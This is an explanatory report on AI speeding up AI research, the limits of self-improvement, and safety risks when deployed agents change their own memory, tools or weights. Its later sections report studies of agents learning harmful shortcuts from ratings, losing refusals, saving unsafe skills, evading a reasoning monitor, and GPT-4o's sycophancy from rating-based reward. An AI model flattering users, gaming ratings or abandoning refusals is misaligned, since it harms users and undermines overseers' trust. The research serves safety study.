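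The pace could have risen for reasons other than AI, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. The acceleration began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours at a time, but METR thinks other causes played a large part in those first months.

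Epoch AI found that progress also sped up earlier, when reasoning models arrived, on three of the four measures it examined. Developers had begun to use more reinforcement learning and to let models compute for longer before answering. This change in training methods can explain the acceleration without assuming that AI was doing the research.

Outsiders can't properly check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could give others a road map for going faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,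 research group says*.

Anthropic's own warning threshold is the point at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August, the company reported an acceleration below a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the threshold.

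AI has therefore probably sped up progress at Anthropic, though the factor may be nearer 1.4 than 2. That factor is for AI's progress on tasks with clear answers, such as coding problems. Nobody has measured whether AI's progress on less well-defined work has sped up as much.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's evidence covers a longer period but only one measure. In November 2026, the company published a chart of the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each actual next token, averaged over OpenAI's own code, which the models did not train on.

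GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to OpenAI, a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics one after another. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability these models gave the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki argues that new abilities appear as the loss falls, even when the differences look small, and that nobody can predict which abilities will appear.

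*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

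This is strong evidence of a change, but weak evidence that AI caused it. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. The forum user gw (2026) gives a similar but more detailed explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Much of the sudden fall could therefore be the delayed result of ordinary human work.

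The shape of the loss curve fits this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that the loss barely moved in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which this measure leaves out. Ord suspects that the curve's shape may partly be a measurement artefact. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little text for the test, and a change in how models divide text into tokens could also distort the comparison.

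Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, which also falls. But Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore make its models much more capable while their pretraining loss stayed the same.

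### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

Suppose that A stands for the ability of the best models. AI of that ability multiplies the speed of research by m(A), but further progress also becomes harder, by a factor d(A), because researchers find the easy improvements first. The pace of progress is then proportional to

m(A) / d(A).

If m grows faster than d as models improve, each advance makes the next one come sooner. If d grows faster, progress slows even though AI helps more every year. METR's estimate of a doubled pace gives a rough value for the ratio of m to d at one moment. To know whether the speed-up reinforces itself, researchers would need to know how that ratio changes as A rises, which one year of data can't show.

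There are some signs that AI already improves the process that makes AI better. The share of research that Claude leads rose steeply between February and August, and staff estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months. METR found no significant bottleneck in computing, data or ideas for better algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

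AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people. According to METR, as quoted by KSL, AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers have described early signs that this could soon change. In July, METR published notes on an economic model of whether feedback could be strong enough to sustain acceleration without outside help. The answer depends on quantities that researchers have only begun to measure.

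The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has drawn bolder conclusions. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026, moved the group's forecasts much earlier. The update's forecasters all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. But their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecasts mostly show what follows if that acceleration continues and add little independent support to METR's finding.

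OpenAI gives a different reason to expect a sudden change. Its models went from modest results in mathematics to a series of major ones after a single upgrade, and Pachocki thinks something similar could "conceivably" happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027. He acknowledges that machine learning depends more than mathematics does on experiments, which require time and computers.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of this kind rely too much on benchmarks. Naam compares these forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their employees actually use AI. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the original *AI 2027* scenario and projections from METR's benchmark implied. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark, but many tasks in daily work can't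 be marked this way. But Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company has not released figures of the same quality, so the findings don't directly contradict METR's.

### Choosing what to research

People still do mainly the work of choosing what to study, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call this research taste. Work that AI doesn't speed up limits how fast the whole process can go, so research taste matters a great deal for whether acceleration can continue.

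Suppose that a researcher used to spend 10% of the time on such decisions and 90% on carrying them out. If AI makes the second part 12 times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/12) ≈ 5.7

times as fast. Even if carrying out the work took no time at all, the total could not rise above 10 times. Anthropic argues that progress would keep compounding even if Claude never acquired good taste, because each person would direct far more work than before. That is right for a while, but on these figures the gains run out once decisions fill the researcher's whole day. For the speed-up to keep feeding on itself, AI would have to improve at making the decisions too.

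Anthropic tested whether Claude models could choose a better next step in research than a researcher had. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions between January and March 2026 at which the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's choice. The proposal from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, was judged better in 51% of the comparisons. In April 2026, Mythos Preview's was judged better in 64%.

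Anthropic deliberately chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong, so these percentages don't mean that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. On 127 other moments, where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative, but it is also uncertain, because each percentage is based on 129 moments and has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, and because a judge from the same family of models may share their preferences.

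Choosing a next step is also easier than choosing a project. In the NanoGPT test, the contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many unoriginal. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the findings that mattered.

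Anthropic suspects that models may eventually acquire taste, just as they learned to explain jokes. It also points out that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so developers may need fewer brilliant ideas than people assume. Both arguments are plausible, but models still fell short on Epoch AI's tasks, which were the ordinary work of a research group and required no great discoveries.

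## What technical limits does self-improvement meet?

To keep improving, a system needs a reliable way to tell good results from bad ones, information its own output doesn't contain, and enough computing power and time for experiments. A shortage of any of these slows it down, but only some of the limits are permanent. Researchers disagree about how much the other limits will hold back a developer whose AI already does much of the research, because the answer depends on quantities nobody has measured well.

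### Producing and checking

Suppose the bank's agent drafts 100 replies, of which 60 are correct. The same model then checks the drafts, and the bank trains it on those it accepts. If it accepts 80% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones, it keeps 48 correct and 12 wrong, so 80% of the training examples are correct. If it accepts 80% of both kinds, it keeps 48 correct and 32 wrong, and the share is still 60%. In general, let p be the share of drafts that are correct, a the share of correct drafts that the check accepts, and b the share of wrong drafts that it accepts. The correct share among the accepted drafts is then

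pa / (pa + (1 − p)b),

which is higher than p only if a is larger than b.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the gain from this filtering the generation-verification gap, which is 20 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. Filtering helps only if the check separates right from wrong better than the drafting already did. This condition is often summarised, less exactly, as checking being more reliable than producing. A model that misread the card rules while drafting will probably misread them again while checking, and then it accepts the wrong draft as readily as a right one.

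Song and colleagues had models answer about 6,300 mathematics questions 128 times each and then rate their own answers. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models gained nothing, even though they solved some of the problems. Larger models did gain, and their gain as a share of the possible improvement grew with the amount of computing used to train them. But when the researchers repeated the cycle of filtering and training, the gain from filtering shrank to about zero within a few rounds, whatever the model's size, and the answers became less varied. These models are old and weak by current standards, but the probable reason for the result doesn't depend on their age. Once a model has learned to give the answers it rates highly, further training on its own ratings can improve it very little.

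A model can also check itself by taking the majority answer from several attempts. If it is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and its attempts are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 65% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports such a gain on three test sets, so a model can get a usable training signal without an answer key. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time, and training on it would reinforce the error.

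### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by how far people can trust them:

| Evaluator | What a good result establishes | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | People may have stated the wrong problem |
| Tests and other programs that run the work | The work succeeds in the cases tried | It may fail in other cases, or exploit the tests |
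| Trained judge, such as a reward model | The work resembles what people approved before | The judge has biases that training can exploit |
| The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | The model prefers this answer | It may be confidently wrong |

In the survey, the systems that improved most tended to use evaluators near the top of this list. The survey describes this as an observed pattern, not a measured law. Developers keep using the evaluators at the bottom because they cover far more kinds of work. In an early study that the survey cites, a language model acting as judge agreed with people about 80% of the time, but it favoured longer answers and answers it had written itself. Training against such a judge can lead to reward hacking.

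The evidence against unaided self-correction is strongest for reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding by Huang and colleagues that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In a study called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. New information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made it rise again. Self-correction works better when the requirement is explicit, such as a word limit, because the model can compare its draft with something definite. Meituan had an outside model diagnose its agent's mistakes for much the same reason.

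Proofs and tests now cover more work, which weakens this limit. In August 2026, Tan and colleagues' count of improvement loops rose from 22 to 55. However, all 33 new loops were in fields where exact answers, tests or simulations can settle whether the work is good, and eight of the 22 fields still had no loops. Automatic checking has therefore spread quickly within the fields that suit it but hardly at all into the others.

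Models can also get better at judging answers, although not automatically. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better answers did not make it better at checking them. Training it to check answers did improve the ones it produced, and on several benchmarks the improvement was about as large as from ordinary training. Judging research is harder. In SoundnessBench, another study in the survey, twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals and consistently overestimated their soundness.

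The most encouraging case is A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later stages of a 30-billion-weight model's training for several weeks without people. According to Chen and colleagues, it noticed that its internal test score kept reaching new highs while an external score did not, and began to treat a high internal score as a warning. A system can evidently detect that its evaluator has stopped working, though this one needed an external score to do so.

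### Training on a model's own output

A model can lose something by training on its own output even if it makes no mistakes, because any sample leaves out some of the rare cases. The simplest example is a "model" that consists of only two numbers, the mean and variance of a normal distribution (the bell curve). The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Take n samples from a distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and estimate its variance as

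s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²,

where x̄ is the average of the samples. Then draw n new samples from the fitted distribution, fit again, and so on.

The sample average lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, so the distances come out slightly too small:

Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right equals nσ². The second equals σ², because the average of n samples has a variance of σ²/n. Dividing the difference by n gives

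E[s²] = (1 − 1/n)σ²,

and after t rounds the expected variance is (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ². With n = 100, about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds. A few lucky runs pull up that average, and in a typical run only about 13% remains.

Rare cases disappear first. When the variance has fallen to 37% of its original level, a value that was three standard deviations from the mean is now about five away. Values at least that extreme used to appear about once in 370 draws, and now appear less than once in a million.

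A 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues made model collapse widely known, showing that models trained repeatedly on their own output lose the tails of the distribution and degenerate. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises later research in which the outcome depends on how good the first model is, how much real data each round keeps, how the sample size changes, and whether new data replace the old or add to them.

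The bell curve shows how much this matters. If 10 of the 100 samples in every round are fresh real data, the expected variance settles at about 95% of the original instead of falling towards zero. If nobody discards anything, and each round adds 100 generated samples to the existing data, the t-th fit multiplies the expected variance by only

1 − 1/(nt²).

The losses shrink so fast that the expected variance never falls below 98%. Language models are much more complicated than two numbers, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* notes that accumulating data prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. Still, the dramatic collapse comes from throwing away the real data, which a developer has no reason to do.

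Filtering with an outside check can also help if the check is broad enough. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) studies whether verification can make a model's own samples useful without new real data, and cites earlier results in which a model improved by training on its own predictions under suitable conditions. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) accepts that a perfect check could stabilise repeated training, but shows that a filter based on one organisation's narrow data removes the variety that training needs and speeds up model collapse.

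Suppose a filter in the bell-curve example rejects every sample more than two standard deviations from the mean as implausible. Each round then keeps about 77% of the variance, however large the sample, and ten rounds leave 8%. A bank that trained its agent only on conversations that looked normal would likewise lose unusual cases such as the lost wallet.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a self-improvement loop degrades if it gets no outside information, but that no practical system needs to run this way. Nobody has yet worked out how little outside information would be enough to prevent the degradation.

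### The part of a cycle that AI can't shorten

A developer with good evaluators and plenty of real data still has to wait for its experiments. Suppose that a development cycle takes 12 months and that 40% of it, or 4.8 months, can't be shortened. If AI makes the rest s times as fast, the cycle takes

4.8 + 7.2/s months.

| Speed of the rest | Length of the cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 time | 12 months |
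| 2 times | 8.4 months |
| 10 times | 5.5 months |
| 100 times | 4.9 months |
| Unlimited | 4.8 months |

If 40% of the cycle's time cannot be shortened, no amount of help makes the cycle more than 2.5 times as fast. The 40% is only an assumption, but *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains why some such share exists. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More computers allow more runs at once, but each run takes just as long unless the chips or methods become faster.

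Adding AI researchers has a similar limit, because a million of them are useful only if they can avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine them. Copies of one model share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But copies can share code and experiment logs immediately, without years of education, so replacing human teams with AI could bring a large one-time increase in how many researchers can usefully work together.

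The fixed share could shrink, because faster chips shorten a run and a developer may learn to get the same answer from a smaller one. The calculation also covers only how often a new version arrives, not how good it is. A 4.8-month cycle could produce a much better model than a 12-month cycle does today, because AI could prepare and analyse far more experiments in the same time.

### Can more research labour replace computing?

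AI research needs both ideas and computing to test them. If AI supplies unlimited research labour while the number of chips stays the same, progress may speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, a developer can make up for scarce computing with more thought, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, scarce computing caps progress.

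Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two opposite answers:

- If total research computing is what matters, σ is 2.58, so labour can readily replace computing.
- If the number of experiments close in size to the largest models is what matters, σ is −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so labour can't replace them at all.

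The estimates differ because computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment on their scale became more expensive. Buying more computing per employee therefore looks like a response to falling prices in the first case and a necessity in the second. The data are too weak to decide between them, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments made up about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but if the true ratio changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong.

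Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the best reply to those who expect computing to stop the acceleration. It starts from their own model, in which the pace of progress is

[½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ]^(1/p), with p = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing and L is research labour, both set to 1 today. When σ is below 1, p is negative, so Lᵖ approaches zero as L grows. If K stays at 1, the pace can therefore never exceed (½)^(1/p) times today's.

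| Elasticity σ | Highest possible pace, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Sceptics often take a value of about 0.7 for σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, from American manufacturing, which would mean the acceleration ends early. Forethought objects that those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. And as algorithms become more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments, so the effective supply of computing isn't fixed. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, in which case limited computing would hardly slow progress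 at first but could slow it a great deal later. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training computing at least 100,000-fold within a year.

One of its arguments is that over the previous decade, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so developers could run fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a hard bottleneck. But developers also hired many more researchers and bought far more computing in those years, which may have hidden a milder one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of the measured improvement may come from a few innovations that help mainly in larger training runs. In that case, some of the apparent progress in software would stop if computing stopped growing.

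Researchers at OpenAI said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing to keep their coding agents for three months, the company reported in November. They evidently think AI labour can replace some computing. But their answers concern a modest trade-off and don't show what would happen if research labour increased a thousandfold.

In practice, computing isn't fixed either. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on it grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the construction time of a very large data centre at one to three years, so over a period of months developers have to work mostly with the computing they have already ordered.

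### When ideas become harder to find

Some easy improvements, such as removing duplicate text from the training data, work only once. So even with enough computing power, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's help grows faster than research gets harder.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, splits this requirement in two. AI must become able to do more kinds of research task, or the tasks left to people will delay the rest. It must also do more work per unit of computing, because a fixed number of chips has to cover a growing number of tasks. For each kind of improvement, Tadepalli asks how many doublings the developer gets from one doubling of cumulative research effort. The answer must be above 1 for both.

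| What has to improve | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 |
| Work per unit of computing | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The second figure is barely above the threshold. It is the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92 on a logarithmic scale) divided by the yearly growth of research staff (0.86). Other published central estimates range from about 0.8 for computer chess to 1.9 for language models, and one published range reaches 4. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't a probability, because the historical data are too noisy to support one. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, so a bottleneck there would make acceleration less likely than this result implies.

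Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious result by following one cycle of the self-improvement loop. They roughly estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient, which raises a model's score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities by about 0.065 points. The loop sustains itself only if that gain increases research effort by at least another 1%, so each point on the index must increase research effort by at least about 15%.

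To see whether AI meets this standard, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff estimated a fourfold gain in productivity in the spring, which works out to about 9% per point. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain, and even the fourfold estimate is probably too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the effect of each point has been growing. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the latest models, whose users at Anthropic have since reported much larger gains.

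The two papers disagree less than their headline results suggest. Both put self-improvement near the threshold where it would sustain itself, and in both, a plausible change in one poorly measured number would move it across that threshold. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in his result, more than all his other inputs together. Developers could measure that rate better than outsiders could.

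### Which limits are permanent?

Two of the limits follow from mathematics, so better models won't remove them. A check that accepts right and wrong answers equally often can't improve a model, and a system that keeps replacing its data with samples of its own output loses variety. Chen and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that a self-training system degenerates if the share of outside information falls towards zero. But these limits apply only to a system cut off from outside information. A bank's agent deals with new customers every day, and AI researchers can run new experiments, so both can draw on such information as long as somebody keeps and checks it.

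The limits on computing and time mostly slow self-improvement. Companies can build data centres and shorten experiments, although some steps will always have to wait for others. Trammell adds that if the tools for dividing up research improve too slowly, full automation could raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that the need for more training data would also slow an acceleration but not stop it.

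Nobody knows yet whether judging open-ended work will always be difficult. Models might learn to assess research proposals reliably, as they learned to assess code. People, or some other system, would still have to decide which questions are worth a proposal.

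## What can go wrong when a deployed system changes itself?

A safety test at launch covers one combination of weights and harness. When the agent stores notes or somebody installs new weights, the combination changes, and the old results may no longer apply. Suppose the bank tests its agent in January with an empty memory. By June the agent has 2,000 notes and reads a few of them before each reply. The model and written instructions haven't changed, but nobody has tested how the agent behaves with those notes in its input.

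The June agent may well get more of the bank's work done. It may also have become more likely to reveal private data or approve payments it should stop, because a rule that keeps any change that raises the success rate doesn't protect qualities the rate doesn't measure.

### How success can teach bad habits

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that has harmful results nobody intended. In one experiment, a customer-service agent served simulated customers for 100 rounds and stored its actions and the feedback. Every ten rounds, the researchers gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour was stable at first, then suddenly became much less safe at round 60. Using the logs, the researchers traced the change to an unreasonable refund the agent had granted shortly before. The agent had received a high rating and learned to associate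 refunds with high ratings.

The exact timing means little because the test used only ten requests and one older model. The team therefore also wrote 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent's memory contained a shortcut that had earned good feedback but would do harm if used for the new request. In the medical example, the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. None of the seven models did anything unsafe without the memories, but with them, leading models of 2025 took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers designed the memories to mislead, so the figure doesn't indicate how often this happens in real use.

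In two further experiments, the team tested whether agents that had improved at ordinary programming would still refuse to write harmful code. The table also shows the effect of a simple remedy, adding a sentence or two to the agent's instructions.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of past service cases | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
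| Memory of programming strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Order of steps in the agent's work | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

For the two kinds of memory, telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules helped, but not nearly enough. The last row is surprising because the new procedure looked harmless. The agent made three attempts and combined them into a final answer. The combining step tended to favour the most detailed attempt, which is sensible for ordinary programming but makes the answer to a harmful request more dangerous.

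Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that even memories that aren't misleading can make an agent less safe. They let agents built on seven models collect experience from harmless tasks only. On a test of harmful requests to a web-browsing agent, GPT-4o complied with 37% before it had any experience and 51% afterwards. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so the increase came from the content of the memories and not the longer input. Most of the memories described how to complete a task, and they seem to have made the agent more inclined to act when it should have refused. Safety did not recover over about 800 steps. Storing examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agent refuse more harmless requests.

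Newer models can also become less safe when they change themselves. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna as personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, finances and health records. It compared agents that could change their own instructions, memory or tools with unchanged copies of the same agents. The agents that changed completed 47.2% of the final test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. However, they failed the safety check in 43.9% of the tasks, while the unchanged copies never failed it.

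That last contrast is misleading, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass. Across all the candidate tests, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). Even this probably overstates the difference, since the researchers were looking for tasks on which only the changed agent would fail. The changes most likely did make the agents less safe, but by less than the original contrast suggests.

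Das and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning before the agent responds. For Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55% of those from changed tools. For example, one agent wrote a tool that removed private details only on request. A fault like that may never appear in the reasoning. Many deployers couldn't use such a monitor because some suppliers encrypt or summarise their models' reasoning.

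### False lessons and unsafe tools

A memory can also be wrong from the start. Memory systems shorten what they store and may drop words like "probably". According to *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), commercial memory products recorded uncertain remarks as facts, and agents then acted on them. For instance, an agent with an outdated budget figure in its memory approved expenses that were over budget. Labelling the memory as uncertain did not prevent such decisions.

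A model can also repeat an error it has learned even when it can work out the correct answer. In one example from *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026), an agent had wrongly learned to double its result in a certain kind of arithmetic problem. It recognised that the correct answer was 61 and still answered 122. In a similar case, the paper's method flagged the error before the agent replied. A bank could likewise use a second program to compare the agent's decision with the one the agent would make without its notes, at least for large payments.

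Outsiders can plant false lessons, since an agent learns from customers' messages and documents that the firm doesn't control. Checking each item for obvious falsehoods isn't enough. *MemForm* (2026) reports that experiences can each be valid and still add up to an unreliable memory, and that a defence at one stage of forming memories may not protect the others.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for reviewing stored lessons. The study covers agents that write their own skill files and sometimes include an unsafe step from a harmful task in an otherwise useful file. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session that contained only harmless requests. Replacing the harmful tasks with harmless ones cut the average rate of such harm from 13.1% to 1.5%, so controlling what an agent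 may learn from is a strong safeguard in itself.

The other safeguard checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when later tasks use it. At the first check, one model looks for unsafe steps and another deletes or narrows them. After that, the system records any harm the skill causes and eventually retires harmful skills. On one agent, this cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of useful work completed also fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a gentler version, which first checked that a repaired skill still worked, harm was 5.3% and the agent completed 52.0% of the work. All the agents ran on the same model, so the figures may not carry over to other models, but the gentler version is a good one for a bank to copy.

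Tools need stricter control than notes because they run as code. Shao and colleagues gave agents pairs of tasks in which a tool written for the first would be useful in the second, where security mattered. Eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a flaw or because the agent used it without the necessary checks. The agents were even worse at judging other people's code. The researchers gave them public software projects containing hidden malicious code, and the best of six models refused only 7.3%. When explicitly told to check for danger, that model still refused only 69%. The researchers recommend an automatic security scan of every new tool but did not test one. Until somebody does, a bank should have a person approve any new tool that can reach customer data or money.

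### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The best-known failure of this kind came from changing a model's weights. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

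OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a fuller account. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such ratings can reward flattery, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

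An invented example shows how a reward that looks useful can do this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight of the ratings, the total rewards are

honest: 0.8 + 0.5w  
flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w.

Training switches from favouring the honest answer to favouring the flattering one when w rises above 0.5. Several small changes, each harmless alone, could together push a model past such a threshold. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually used in training.

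OpenAI had most of the usual safeguards. The new version did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery, and the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause the problem. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test and trial results were good, and later called that the wrong decision.

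Withdrawing the update went much better. It reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked only because the old version was still available and the change was striking enough to notice, and users were still exposed to the update for several days.

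OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process, promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the figures look good, and planned a trial phase for volunteers. These are sensible responses, but the account was written a few days after the rollback, too early to show whether they work. The lesson for a bank that trains on customer ratings is to judge new versions by something other than those ratings, as Meituan does with its promotion gate.

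### When fine-tuning weakens refusals

A model learns to refuse dangerous requests in training, and later training can undo some of that. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can happen even when the new data are harmless and nobody intends it. In tests by Wang, Hu and colleagues (*Safety Offset Learning*, 2026), ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage. The damage was much greater when the examples taught the model to answer harmless requests it would originally have refused, and it couldn't learn this as a narrow exception.

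A bank could run into this by accident. Suppose its agent refuses to explain to worried customers how card fraud works, so the bank fine-tunes it on good answers to such questions. The agent might learn to answer those questions, or to refuse less in general. Wang and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in larger models is uncertain.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attempts to get around the models' safety training from single digits to as much as 87%, though the researchers had specially selected the recordings. Das and colleagues cite another 2026 result that matters more to a bank, in which harmless training for helpfulness damaged models' ability to keep private information in its proper context. A test that covers only dangerous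 requests would miss this damage.

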